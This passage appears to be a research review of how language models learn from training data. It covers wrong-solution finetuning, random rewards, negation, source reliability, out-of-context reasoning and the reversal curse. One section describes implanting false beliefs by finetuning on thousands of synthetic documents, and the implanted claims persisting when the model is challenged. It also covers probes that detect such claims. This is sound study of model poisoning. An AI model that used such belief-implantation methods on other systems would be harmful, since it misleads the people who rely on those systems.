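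Unrelated text could help by correcting for a language model's tendency to favour common phrases whatever the question. Suppose a model gives "salt water", the more common phrase, a probability of 0.02 and "table salt" 0.01 as answers to the question about compounds. A second copy, trained on answers that have nothing to do with their questions, may largely ignore the question and give the two phrases 0.01 and 0.001. Subtracting the second copy's log-probabilities from the first's ranks the answers by the ratio of their probabilities, which is 2 for "salt water" and 10 for "table salt", so the correct answer ranks first. In this case the contrast brings out knowledge that the popularity of "salt water" had hidden.

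This explanation would account for the rise from 66% to 70%. The further rise to 81% required wrong options that belonged to the question, and latent knowledge, learned habits, or both could explain it. A direct test would hide the question from both copies and see whether the system could still pick the right option. A score well above 25%, the rate expected from guessing among four options, would mean that the options alone contain clues to the answer. Hamdan and Yuret's main experiments do not include this control.

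Even if the latent-knowledge explanation is correct, the result shows only that the model can recognise a correct answer, not that it would produce one unaided. The correct answer was among the options at test time, and the researchers note that their system can't easily generate text.

### Imitating solutions that end in a wrong answer

Long solutions contain much more than their final answers, so imitating them can help a model even when those answers are wrong. Yang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Unearthing Gems from Stones*, finetuned a Qwen2.5 model with 14 billion parameters on 19,000 long solutions, either all with correct final answers or all with wrong ones. Both sets used the same problems. On AIME 2024, accuracy rose from 10.0% to 52.8% with correct solutions and to 41.7% with wrong ones. On AIME 2025, it rose from 13.3% to 39.4% with correct solutions and to 34.0% with wrong ones.

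The wrong solutions therefore gave about three quarters of the benefit of correct ones. The researchers read them and found models checking their own work, correcting mistakes and trying other approaches. A student model can learn these habits from a solution whether or not its final answer is correct. Yang and colleagues then developed a method that splits each wrong solution into steps, asks two other models to judge every step, and reduces or reverses the penalty on steps that both consider correct.

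In *Learning from Mistakes*, Tian, Ma and colleagues (2026) reported that finetuning on wrong solutions sometimes improved models more than finetuning on correct ones. They had Qwen3-8B solve maths problems, sorted the solutions by whether the final answer was correct, and used the two sets to finetune separate copies of five other models, some smaller and some larger. The two sets gave broadly similar results on maths tests. The table shows average accuracy on three tests of general knowledge and reasoning, which are a different kind of task from the training problems.

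| Model | Before finetuning | After correct solutions | After wrong solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 24.1 | 41.5 | 52.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 44.5 | 51.4 | 66.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 53.2 | 65.9 | 75.8 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 55.6 | 71.3 | 81.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 23.1 | 36.7 | 51.1 |

Tian and colleagues argue that a model soon overfits to correct solutions because they resemble one another, while the variety among mistakes keeps it exploring. Models finetuned on wrong solutions did spread their probability more widely and used words such as "wait" and "maybe" more often.

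However, many of the solutions marked wrong may have been correct. The researchers used another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to classify each error. For 2,599 of the 3,660 maths solutions, or 71%, it attributed the error to the grading, either because the reference answer was incorrect or because the grading program had misread a correct answer. Some of these classifications may be wrong, but if they are roughly right, the experiment mostly compared correct solutions with other correct solutions that had been marked wrong.

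Genuine errors can also leave most of a solution intact. In one of the paper's examples, the task is to find a car's average speed from a graph of the distance it has covered. The model misreads the scale, taking each step on the axis as 40 miles instead of 20. It then correctly adds up the distance, counts five hours and divides, which gives 64 miles per hour instead of 32. A student trained to imitate this solution gets one false reading along with a sound method for calculating average speed.

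The results were weaker in the other direction, when Tian and colleagues trained models on solutions to MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, and tested them on maths. Gemini attributed only 23% of the supposed errors in these solutions to the grading. Training on wrong solutions improved maths scores more than training on correct ones for three of the five models, but it made almost no difference for the 32-billion-parameter model and was slightly worse for the 14-billion-parameter one. This pattern would make sense if sound reasoning in the "wrong" maths solutions caused much of the original benefit, though the two data sets also differ in subject and size.

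Some of the improvement may also come from a change in answer format. Before finetuning, Llama-3.1-8B scored 66.5% on MMLU but only 0.5% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version with up to ten options per question, where guessing would give about 10%. A score so far below chance suggests that the model often gave answers the grading program couldn't read. Training on either kind of solution could fix this without improving the model's reasoning.

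### Wrong answers that look right

Wrong solutions may be more useful as negative examples if they are convincing. In *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal*, Di, Han and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write such solutions by reversing the usual reward, so that wrong answers with orderly, plausible reasoning received the highest reward. The researchers then used DPO to train other models to prefer their own correct solutions to these wrong ones.

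They applied this to three models already trained with reinforcement learning and tested them on seven benchmarks. Average accuracy rose by less than one percentage point for each model. The abstract reports a gain of 2.03%, which matches the gain over a model finetuned to imitate wrong solutions, not over one trained with reinforcement learning alone. Results on individual benchmarks were mixed. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, accuracy rose from 85.7% to 90.4% on ARC but fell from 39.9% to 36.4% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

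The comparison methods did worse. Finetuning on wrong solutions, as Tian and colleagues had done, and using ordinary wrong responses in DPO both lowered the average for all three models. A model that has already learned to reason at length may gain too little from the sound parts of a wrong solution to offset the errors it learns from the rest. Di and colleagues' results and those on ARC both favour plausible wrong answers over obvious ones, but the advantage was small in models that had already been through reinforcement learning.

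### When random rewards work too

All these experiments rest on the assumption that any improvement comes from the information in the labels. Research on spurious rewards, which bear little or no relation to correctness, casts doubt on that. Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with randomly assigned rewards. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of noisy rewards, the model's accuracy on 500 MATH problems rose by 21.4 points, versus 29.1 with true rewards. Rewarding incorrect answers also raised some Qwen scores. But Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse, and Qwen's gains largely disappeared on AIME 2025.

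One explanation is that the test problems were already in the model's training data. When researchers gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH problem, it completed the rest correctly 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. A model that can reproduce the questions may also have memorized the answers, and almost any training that makes it more consistent could bring them out. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) notes that Qwen's technical report acknowledges possible contamination because MATH's training and test problems are so similar.

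*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) used a program to generate new arithmetic problems to rule out memorization. Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved steadily on these problems with correct rewards. With random or incorrect rewards, it stayed near its original level or made small, unstable gains, and with inverted rewards, its performance collapsed.

Shao and colleagues instead suspect a feature of GRPO called clipping, which limits how far each update can change a token's probability. With a limit of 20%, an update stops raising a token's probability from 0.01 once it reaches 0.012. A token that starts at 0.90 can never hit the limit, because a 20% rise would take it above 1. Random rewards and penalties would otherwise cancel on average, but clipping blocks more of the increases for unlikely tokens, so the model's existing tendencies grow stronger. One such tendency in Qwen2.5-Math-7B is reasoning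 in the style of computer code, which happens to work well on maths problems. Others reply that this bias is too small to matter and that random rewards harm stronger models less because fewer of their responses are wrong.

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, found that random rewards also produced gains on newly generated problems, so contamination can't explain all of the gains. They compared two versions of OLMo-2-7B, one from the end of pretraining and one from slightly later, after its developers had begun training it on more carefully chosen data. They trained both versions on the same responses with the same random rewards. When the responses came from the earlier version, that version gained an average of 0.6 points over 16 runs, while the later one gained 4.5. Since the responses were the same, the difference must come from the model being trained.

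In its best run, the later version rose from 13.5% to 80.0%. The average gain was far smaller, so most random rewards did little. Picking the best of 16 runs requires correct answers, but that choice supplies at most 4 bits of information (log2 16), far too little to teach arithmetic, so the model must already have been close to solving the problems. Mao and colleagues also replaced the questions with random tokens. When the prompt kept the instruction to solve a maths problem, one version of the model still rose from 20.5% to 68.5% in its best run, but it never exceeded 23% without that instruction.

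These results weaken the evidence from Zhu and colleagues' main model, which was also Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Its pass@1 on MATH rose by 12.5 points with penalties alone, but random rewards have produced larger gains on problems from the same collection. A run that penalised randomly chosen responses would show how much of the 12.5 points depended on penalising the wrong ones, but their main comparisons don't include one. The AIME 2025 results are more convincing, because the competition took place after the model's release and random rewards produced little gain on it.

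### Can reinforcement learning go beyond the base model?

In 2025, Yue and colleagues argued that reinforcement learning with checked answers mostly shifts probability towards solutions that a base model can already produce. They found that trained models did better on the first attempt but could fall behind the base model when both were given many attempts. The results of Zhu and colleagues partly agree. GRPO lowered pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, on MATH and AMC23, but raised it by one problem on AIME 2025.

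The new arithmetic problems provide some evidence that training can add abilities. After training with correct rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B did better than its best of 16 attempts per problem before training, and it couldn't have memorised the answers. But a model that solves a problem 1% of the time will fail all 16 attempts in 85% of cases, so the improvement doesn't show that the model couldn't solve these problems before.

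The disagreement is partly about what counts as an ability. Mao and colleagues compared two versions of OLMo-2-7B that both solved 3.5% of a set of arithmetic problems. After the same training with correct rewards, one version's best run reached 8.5% and the other's reached 55%. One was much better prepared to learn, though the usual score didn't show it. Training brought out an existing ability if "ability" includes whatever a model can quickly learn, but added a new one if it includes only what the model can already do.

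Negative-only training also teaches a model little about problems it never solves. Suppose a model gives eight different wrong answers to an AIME problem. Under GRPO it learns nothing from them, because GRPO compares each answer's score with the group's average and all eight score the same. Penalizing each wrong answer does change the model, but ruling out 8 of 1,000 equally likely answers gives only about 0.01 bits of information about the right one. To solve such a problem, the model must rely on knowledge from pretraining or on methods that improved while it practised other problems.

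## Do models learn a denial from training text that states it?

In the experiments on penalties, a trainer marked each wrong answer from outside the text, but ordinary documents have no such marks. If an article contains the sentence "She did not win the prize", the only sign that she didn't win is the word "not", which the model learns to predict like any other word.

### What next-word prediction rewards

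Suppose the training text contains the sentence "Ana Reyes did not win the Halden Prize", where both the person and the prize are invented. As in the earlier salt water example, the loss has no term that marks the denied claim as false.

Two models could match in the probability they give each word of this sentence, yet one could answer "no" and the other "yes" when asked whether Ana Reyes won. Their losses on the sentence would still be identical, because the question isn't part of it.

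Training on "Ana Reyes did not win the Halden Prize" could even strengthen the false claim that she won. It makes "Halden Prize" more likely after "Ana Reyes did not win the". If the model represents the similarly worded "Ana Reyes won the" in a similar way, the same change to its weights will make "Halden Prize" more likely there too. A penalty on "Ana Reyes won the Halden Prize" would lower the probability of that sentence directly.

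The text after a denial can reward reading it correctly. If the next sentence begins "She congratulated the", a model that takes the "not" into account will find "winner" easier to predict. But the denial is still in the context, so the model doesn't have to remember it. Training rewards storing the denial only if it helps predict another document, such as a profile that lists Reyes among the losing finalists. A model could therefore be good at understanding negation in a prompt but poor at remembering denials from training.

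### Tests of negation in the prompt

Early language models often ignored negation in their input. In 2020, Nora Kassner and Hinrich Schütze found that models were about as likely to produce an incorrect negation as a true statement. *Language models are not naysayers* (2023) reported that larger models did hardly any better on inferences involving negation, and that the largest often did worse. In *This is not a Dataset* (2023), García-Ferrero, Altuna and colleagues tested models on about 400,000 true and false sentences and found that the models failed to interpret negation. *Suppressing Pink Elephants with Direct Principle Feedback* (2024) notes that telling a model not to mention a topic can make it more likely to mention it.

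More recent models do better on simple cases. Vrabcová, Kadlčík and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Roots of the Negation Problem*, gave nine models a premise and asked whether a second sentence followed from it. The second sentences came in pairs that differed only in negation, such as "Quay premiered in LA" and "Quay didn't premiere in LA". The researchers excluded neutral cases, so exactly one sentence in each pair followed from the premise. Some premises were facts from Wikipedia and others were short captions of everyday scenes.

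The table gives the English results. The first two columns of figures show the relative drop in accuracy when the sentence contained a negation. The last two show how often a model gave opposite answers to the two sentences in a pair, as it should. Random guessing would give opposite answers half the time.

| Model | Fall in accuracy, facts (%) | Fall in accuracy, captions (%) | Opposite answers, facts (%) | Opposite answers, captions (%) |
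|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 12.2 | 7.6 | 73.5 | 81.2 |
| Llama 8B | 7.4 | 8.6 | 88.6 | 86.9 |
| Llama 70B | 1.4 | 5.1 | 94.8 | 92.3 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 28.0 | 33.8 | 64.8 | 62.4 |
| Qwen 7B | 5.3 | 16.9 | 89.5 | 77.4 |
| Qwen 72B | 2.4 | 14.1 | 92.7 | 80.9 |
| Mistral 12B | 8.6 | 5.2 | 87.9 | 87.1 |
| Mistral 22B | 3.6 | 24.3 | 91.5 | 66.8 |
| Mistral 123B | 1.5 | 11.1 | 91.3 | 80.6 |

On factual premises, the largest models lost almost no accuracy. Size helped less with captions, where the smallest Mistral model lost the least accuracy in its family. Vrabcová and colleagues suggest that captions leave more for the model to fill in from common sense. Barreto and Jana (2025), in *This is not a Disimprovement*, found that within a model family, accuracy tracked attention to negation words more closely than it tracked size. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability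 Operators* (2026) found that expressing the same negation with a prefix instead of the word "not" can also make a large difference.

Judging someone else's sentence is easier for a model than producing an answer that respects a "not". Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, asked models questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?", to which any city except Madrid is a correct answer. They counted only cases where the model had answered the ordinary question correctly. On average, Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters repeated their original answer to 61%, 53% and 37% of the negated questions. Two commercial models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, did so for 52% and 40%.

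People rarely ask such questions, so some of the failures may come from models treating the "not" as a mistake. But the models repeated an answer more often when they had been more confident in it. If they were using elimination, being certain that Madrid is the capital should have made it easier to rule Madrid out.

### Why the original answer survives

*How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studied the internals of six open models as they completed phrases such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". For each prompt, the study compared the scores a model gave to two possible next words, one correct with the negation and one correct without it. The models preferred the right word for 92% to 97% of the positive prompts but only 45% to 58% of the negated ones. One failure was "An animal that cannot fly is a bird".

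Yet adding the negation moved the scores in the right direction for at least 95% of the pairs. Suppose "frog" is 20 times as likely as "mammal" after "An animal that is an amphibian is a". If inserting "not" before the last "a" makes "frog" only twice as likely, the model has responded to the negation but still prefers the wrong answer.

The researchers traced part of the problem to attention, which lets a model draw on earlier words. In later layers, attention promoted words associated with the negated concept, so "amphibian" still made "frog" more likely. When they blocked most of this late attention, accuracy on negated prompts rose to between 64% and 69%. These figures are somewhat optimistic because they come from whichever starting layer worked best for each model. Zhou and colleagues found that this tendency develops during pretraining.

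Yoon and colleagues found that models handle "not" by weakening the original answer and promoting a default alternative of the same kind, such as Paris when the answer is a capital city. This resembles the effect of a penalty, which mostly raises the probability of answers that were already likely. Predictably, a model whose default is Paris is more likely to go wrong when asked what is *not* the capital of France. Giving the right kind of answer to a negated question therefore doesn't show that the model used the original answer to work out what to exclude.

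### Learning to discount an unreliable source

When a denial is in the prompt, the model can read the word "not" as it answers. After training, the model no longer has the text, so the denial can affect later answers only through changes to the weights. Krasheninnikov et al. (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, studied whether ordinary finetuning can teach a model to absorb some statements less than others.

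They took 4,000 famous people and gave them aliases made of random letters. A definition linked an alias to a person, as in "qwerty xyz Cleopatra". The first word was a tag, another random string, which stood for the source of the definition. The researchers then finetuned Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, in two stages:

- In the first stage, the model saw definitions along with questions and answers about the aliases. After a definition with the reliable tag, the answers fitted the named person, so "What did xyz do?" had the answer "Queen". After one with the unreliable tag, they never did.
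- In the second stage, the model saw only definitions of new aliases, with the same two tags. All of them were correct by the standard of the later test, but nothing in the training data showed this.

When the researchers asked about the new aliases, the model's answers more often fitted the definitions with the reliable tag. It had learned in the first stage how much weight to give each source, and this changed what it learned in the second stage. They call this implicit meta-learning, because the model learns how to learn although no part of the loss explicitly rewards it. They describe the differences as "small but significant". The effect became noticeable at about one billion parameters and grew with model size. It also appeared in several other models.

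The training losses for the two kinds of definition were essentially identical, but the model used the definitions differently when answering questions. A low loss on a statement therefore doesn't show that a model has accepted it.

The unreliable tag worked much like "is not", since its definitions always named the wrong person in the first stage. But the experiment can't show that the model stored a denial. Ruling out one person among 4,000 provides only about 0.0004 bits of information, so a model that remembered "qwe is not Curie" would answer questions about qwe hardly better than one that had ignored the definition. The lower scores for the unreliable tag are therefore consistent with the model either storing the denial or ignoring the definition.

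The researchers also trained probes on the model's activations after the first stage, as it answered questions about an alias, but the probes could not identify which tag had introduced that alias. This suggests that the model wasn't retrieving a definition together with a note that it was false. The discounting may happen earlier, when training changes the weights. In support of this, training on a definition and training on its matching questions tended to change the weights in more similar directions when the definition was reliable than when it was unreliable. The researchers couldn't establish what causes this difference.

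When the researchers asked directly for the name behind an alias, the gap between the two tags was larger, but the model did best on definitions with a third tag it had never seen before. This doesn't fit a simple account of trust. If the first stage had simply taught the model to trust the reliable source, it should have done best on definitions from that source, as it did when the researchers combined both stages into one.

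In a smaller experiment, Krasheninnikov and colleagues replaced the random tags with "is" and "is not" and trained the model only on the definitions, so it could rely only on what it had learned about these words in pretraining. The model linked aliases to names better after "is" than after "is not". But on questions about the person's attributes, such as the country where they had lived, it did no better after "is" than after "is not". Equal scores on those questions could mean the model had absorbed both kinds of statement or neither.

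Models don't always apply affirmative statements to new questions either. In *Out-of-Context Abduction*, Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025) finetuned GPT-4o on descriptions of three invented chatbots. When given examples of the chatbots' behaviour, the model could reliably name only the one that always replied in German. A model that fails to use a denial may therefore have trouble using any stored statement, so a fair test needs a matching affirmative version.

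### How deeply finetuning implants a fact

Training text can also counter a claim without denying it, by stating an incompatible fact. If only one person can win the Halden Prize, articles about Ben Okafor's victory imply that Ana Reyes did not win. Whether this works depends on how firmly the model learns the new fact and whether it drops the old claim.

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested this with 24 false claims, such as that cakes should bake at 450°F rather than 350°F. For each claim, a language model wrote news articles, textbook passages and other documents that treated it as true. The researchers finetuned Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 of these documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages, with a loss like that used in pretraining. They compared finetuning with a persuasive prompt and with a method that edits the model's weights directly.

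A model that only repeats "450°F" when asked about baking temperatures might have just memorised a phrase, so the researchers also gave the models tasks in which the claim mattered indirectly, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance costs. The finetuned and prompted models generally acted on the false claims, except for the most implausible ones, while the directly edited models did poorly.

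When challenged, finetuned models held to the false claims more firmly than prompted models did. In one test, the researchers told the model that it had just been "finetuned on something false" and should answer from common sense. This lowered the prompted model's agreement with the claims substantially, but the finetuned model's only slightly. Finetuned models also kept affirming most of the claims through four rounds of debate with a second model that pointed out contradictions. Even when Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, spent up to 1,200 tokens on an implanted claim, it seldom changed its position. A denial in the prompt therefore does little to correct a claim that a model has learned from thousands of documents.

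*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) tried to combine the two approaches. It finetunes a model on documents that each come after a tagged statement of a fact the document assumes, so that the model learns to treat tagged facts as true. This worked better than an ordinary prompt, but when challenged repeatedly, the model gave up the facts more readily than models finetuned on 10,000 documents about a single fact.

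Finetuning worked less well for claims that contradict basic knowledge. A model trained on documents in which gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but it could identify the law as false when asked to criticise a text that relied on it. Whether the model "believes" the law depends on the test, so a single question is poor evidence of what the model learned from training.

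Slocum and colleagues also trained probes on ordinary true and false statements and applied them to the implanted claims. For most topics, the probes classified the implanted claim as true and the original fact as false. This is some evidence that an incompatible fact can displace an old one, although some of the documents may have explicitly contradicted the original fact. But the probes don't measure how firmly a model holds a claim, because they gave similar results for prompted models, which abandoned the claims under pressure.

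A stricter test checked for any consistent difference between implanted falsehoods and true statements. The researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller Llama model and trained probes to separate true from false, testing each probe on a topic left out of its training. The probes detected most of the implanted falsehoods but missed all those about events after the model's original training data ended, and three of the five about plausible earlier events. Implanted falsehoods were hardest to detect when they contradicted little or nothing the model had already learned.

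Even then, the training can leave other traces. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) found signs of the implanted topic in the model's activations after similar finetuning. Using fewer documents or adding unrelated text reduced these traces but also affected how much the model's answers agreed with the false fact.

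## Can a model assemble a fact from hints scattered through its training data?

Slocum and colleagues implanted claims using thousands of documents that stated them. In other experiments, each document gives only a small clue to the fact, and none states it. *Connecting the Dots* calls the ability to work out a fact from such clues inductive out-of-context reasoning. "Inductive" means the answer depends on many documents taken together.

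The paper's definition starts with a latent, such as the identity of a hidden city. One process generates training documents from the latent, and another generates test questions from it. The questions must differ in form from the documents, and answering them well must require learning the latent. For example, the documents might give distances to the hidden city, while a question asks what people eat there.

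### The hidden-city experiment

The five hidden cities were Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos, each with a random code number. The training documents compared each one with 500 known cities at least 2,000 kilometres away. Each comparison used one question about distance and one about direction, both in five wordings, which gave 5,000 documents per hidden city. Comparisons among the hidden cities brought the total to 5,045.

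A program calculated each true distance, added a random error of up to 200 kilometres in either direction, converted about half of the results to miles and rounded to the nearest hundred. One document gives the distance between Santiago and City 50337 as 11,800 kilometres. Another places City 50337 north of Kinshasa. Every document began with an instruction saying that a GPS company used the codes for cities around the world, so the model didn't have to discover that the codes stood for real places.

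The researchers finetuned ten copies of GPT-3.5, using new code numbers for each. The models' estimates of distances to known cities left out of training were wrong by an average of 283 kilometres. The models did worse on cities less than 2,000 kilometres away, probably because their training included no distances that short. A model could therefore identify City 50337 as Paris and still estimate its distance from Paris poorly.

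The models named the right city 56% of the time. They also gave the correct local food a probability of 57%, compared with 20% for guessing, when the four other options came from nearby countries. To answer the food question, a model has to work out the country before it can recall a dish. The models also consistently beat the baseline on questions about the country itself.

When the options in a multiple-choice question are France and its closest neighbours, even a model without this finetuning tends to pick France, because it is in the middle. To make the choice fair for Paris, the researchers instead offered the countries closest to Belgium, but not Belgium itself, so that France was no longer in the middle. They then compared the finetuned models with the original model on the same questions.

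### Why the comparison uses other code names

For open questions such as "What is City 50337?", the researchers used the same kind of comparison as for the functions described earlier. They measured how often a finetuned model gave each correct answer when asked about any of the five codes.

Suppose a model answers "Paris" 60% of the time and each of the other four cities 10% of the time, whichever code is in the question. It scores 60% on City 50337, which is Paris, but averages 20% over the five codes. That average equals the comparison level, which correctly indicates that the model can't tell the codes apart. A model that had matched every code to its city would average 100%, and the comparison level would still be 20%.

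This comparison rules out a general preference for Paris, but it doesn't correct for the choice of cities. When the hidden city was Ankara, GPT-3.5 answered Istanbul, even when the researchers added distances to nearby cities within Turkey. Ankara is about 350 kilometres from Istanbul, roughly as far as London is from Paris, so distances should separate the two pairs about equally well. Yet the models could tell London from Paris. The researchers attribute the error to a strong bias from pretraining towards well-known cities, and chose the five famous ones to get around it. The 56% would probably be much lower for a random selection of the world's cities.

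### Coins, functions and parity

In the coin task, each document reported the result of one flip of a coin with a name such as KLS. Two of the four coins were fair, one favoured heads, and one favoured tails. The two biased coins landed on their favoured side equally often, either 70% or 80% of the time depending on the run. Telling a 70% coin from an 80% one with 90% confidence takes at least 122 flips, so a model had to combine many documents.

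When the researchers asked which of the two biases a coin had, every model was more likely to answer 80%. But models trained on 80% coins were even more likely to give that answer, and this difference alone was enough to classify 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all eight GPT-4 models correctly. Training on the flips had therefore changed the models' weights in the right way, even though every model's most likely answer was the same. The models also exaggerated the bias, giving heads a probability of over 90% for a coin that landed heads 80% of the time.

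In the function task, models correctly defined x − 1 about 65% of the time but showed no sign of identifying x + 5, often answering x + 1, x + 2 or x + 3 instead. The researchers could not explain the difference. Because functions this simple are common in pretraining text, they also tested constants of up to about 1,000, and the models could still define functions such as x + 883. A model that knew only that the function added or subtracted a constant in that range would have roughly a 1 in 2,000 chance of guessing correctly.

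Another version removed the names. Each document showed three inputs and outputs of one of two functions, chosen at random, and nothing indicated that there were two. When models were asked to pick both functions from a list of five, they did poorly, though better than the baseline. A name like "City 50337" may therefore help a model by giving it something to link the hidden fact to.

The parity task comes closest to elimination. Eight variables with random names each had the value 0 or 1, and each document gave the parity (odd or even) of the sum of four, five or six of them. Such formulas can together determine the values. In a smaller example, if X1 + X2, X2 + X3 and X1 + X2 + X3 are all odd, then X1 and X3 must both differ from X2, and only X1 = 0, X2 = 1, X3 = 0 fits. Each formula rules out half of the possible assignments without stating the value of any variable.

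Formulas with an even number of terms can't determine the values by themselves, because swapping every 0 for a 1 and every 1 for a 0 leaves their parity unchanged. A model therefore needed the five-term formulas to work out which variables were 1. Some of these formulas give a variable's value on their own. The program could pick the same variable more than once, and in a sum such as A + A + B + B + C the repeated terms cancel, so the parity gives the value of C. This happens in about 18% of five-term formulas, or 6% of all documents if the three lengths were equally common. With 32,000 documents, that is roughly 240 for each variable. Most documents don't reveal any variable's value on their own, but a model could have learned the values from the ones that do.

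After this training, GPT-3.5 gave the correct values an average probability of 80%, compared with 50% for guessing. It could also use the values in other tasks, such as choosing which of two words a short program would print. The 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 also beat the baseline, after training on twelve times as many examples. The smaller version was better at stating the values directly.

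### GPT-4 and hints in the prompt

The researchers tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on four tasks, not including the one with named functions, and GPT-4 did better on all four. On the hidden-cities task, it also predicted distances more accurately, with an error of about 180 kilometres. On the other three, it was no better at predicting the training data but still better at answering questions about the hidden fact, so its advantage there must have come from how it used what it had learned. OpenAI hadn't published how the two models differ, so the comparison can't show that size was the cause.

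The researchers also put up to 200 of the documents in a prompt instead of finetuning on them. GPT-3.5 had to answer without writing out any reasoning. It essentially failed on cities, coins and parity, and did worse than the finetuned models on functions. Increasing the number of documents from 10 to 200 brought little or no improvement. Two hundred random parity formulas would almost certainly determine all eight values, so on that task the model failed even though the prompt contained enough information.

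*Connecting the Dots* takes this as evidence that the finetuned models worked out the latent during training. If they had instead recalled separate documents and combined them when asked, they should have done better with the documents in the prompt. But the researchers chose tasks that suited finetuning and didn't try to improve the prompts. Letting the model reason step by step would also have been a fairer test of what it could do with 200 formulas.

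### Combining two learned facts

Results were much weaker when models had to combine two facts about invented people. Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models are Limited in Out-of-Context Knowledge Reasoning*, finetuned the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 until it correctly answered over 90% of questions about its training facts. They then asked questions that required two of those facts. The table shows the percentage it answered correctly when it had learned the facts in training and when the prompt contained them.

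| Facts available | Question | Guessing | Learned in training | In the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The birth years of two people | Were they born in the same year? | 50.0 | 50.8 | 100.0 |
| One person's birth year, and who shares it | When was the other person born? | 5.0 | 5.0 | 100.0 |
| Whether each of two people shares a birth year with a third | Were the two born in the same year? | 50.0 | 50.5 | 89.3 |

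Putting the two facts next to each other in the training text raised these scores by at most two points. Adding thousands of worked examples of the same kind of inference raised them to 56.0%, 7.5% and 59.5%.

Hu and colleagues then trained the model to write out the facts it needed before answering. Accuracy on the first question rose to 93.5%, so the model had stored the birth years but hadn't retrieved them unprompted. The other two questions stayed near chance because the model never named the person who shared a birth year. It had been trained on questions about whether two named people were born in the same year, which gave it little practice at producing one name from the other.

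Several differences could explain why models succeeded with the hidden cities but failed with the birthdays. Each hidden city had thousands of clues, all pointing to a place the model already knew well. The birthday questions depended on two facts about people the model had never encountered before. Hu and colleagues also tested only models with up to 13 billion parameters, and Imran and colleagues note that earlier studies found that out-of-context deduction improved steadily as models grew.

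In 2025, Ryan Greenblatt reported that more recent models could combine two and even three facts from pretraining without writing out any steps. For example, naming the winner of the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year Taylor Swift was born requires knowing that she was born in 1989 and that Camilo José Cela won that year. Pretraining text usually repeats such facts many times and in many forms, so these results don't show that a model could do the same with facts that appeared only in a narrow finetuning set.

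### The reversal curse

Hu and colleagues relate the failure to name the second person to the reversal curse, in which a model that learns a fact in one direction often can't answer a question about it in the other. The term comes from a 2023 paper by Lukas Berglund and colleagues. *Energy-Based Transformers are Scalable Learners and Thinkers* (2025) gives the example of a model that learns to answer "Who is Tom Cruise's mother?" with "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" but can't say who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is, and notes that researchers have found the problem in models of every size.

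Next-word prediction may explain this. When the training text mentions Cruise first, the loss rewards the model for predicting "Pfeiffer" from "Cruise", but never for predicting "Cruise" from "Pfeiffer". The two statements are logically equivalent but require different predictions.

A reversed question is a fair test only if the original fact implies its answer. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that swapping the two sides of "A is B" does not always give a valid statement. "Lagos is a city" doesn't imply that any given city is Lagos, so a model that reversed it would be wrong. As its title indicates, the paper studies masked diffusion models, which have less trouble with reversal. These models fill in hidden words anywhere in a text instead of always predicting the next one.

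The reversal curse doesn't affect every task. Models in the function experiment could find an input that produces a given output, even though their training data always gave the input first. The researchers suggest that once the models had identified the function, they could use what they already knew about inverting functions. There is no similar rule for working out a son's name from his mother's.

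Another approach is to add the missing direction to the data. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025) used a language model to write out what each training sentence implied. For instance, given "trillips are taller than zax", it should write "zax are shorter than trillips". Adding these sentences can make the finished model more useful, but it weakens any claim that the model inferred the reversed statement during training, because the model has seen that statement.

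### Working out an identity from behaviour

Abduction means reasoning from observations to the explanation that fits them best. Imran and colleagues tested it with their three invented chatbots, which the finetuning data described without giving any examples of their replies. Pangolin always answered in German, Albatross gave only wrong yes-or-no answers, and Axolotl used words beginning with vowels. The researchers then showed the model replies in one of these styles, as if it had written them, and asked it for its name.

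GPT-4o called itself Pangolin 49% of the time before seeing any replies, and at least 84% of the time after seeing one or more German replies. The German replies therefore raised the odds of "Pangolin" about fivefold, which is evidence of inference, but much weaker evidence than 84% would be without that baseline. Replies full of words beginning with vowels made the model *less* likely to call itself Axolotl. The smaller GPT-4o mini failed with all three chatbots.

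In a second experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4o in seven rounds on replies with more and more words beginning with vowels. The version already trained on the descriptions took four rounds to reach the point where 50% of its words began with vowels, while a version without them took all seven. The descriptions seem to have helped the model learn the behaviour. However, it called itself Axolotl more often only at first, and by the end did so less often than at the start, so it may not have identified the chatbot it was imitating. It may also have forgotten the descriptions as training continued.

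Models can also describe a tendency that their training data shows only through examples. According to *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025), Betley and colleagues finetuned models on choices that followed one pattern, such as always taking the riskier option, and some of the models then called themselves risky. A fixed shift in a model's activations may be enough to explain some results of this kind. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) describes how training a model to give 19th-century bird names made it behave more generally as if it belonged to that century. The data didn't require that conclusion, since a preference for old bird names would have explained the data equally well. The same kind of learning can produce false associations.

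### Facts removed from pretraining data

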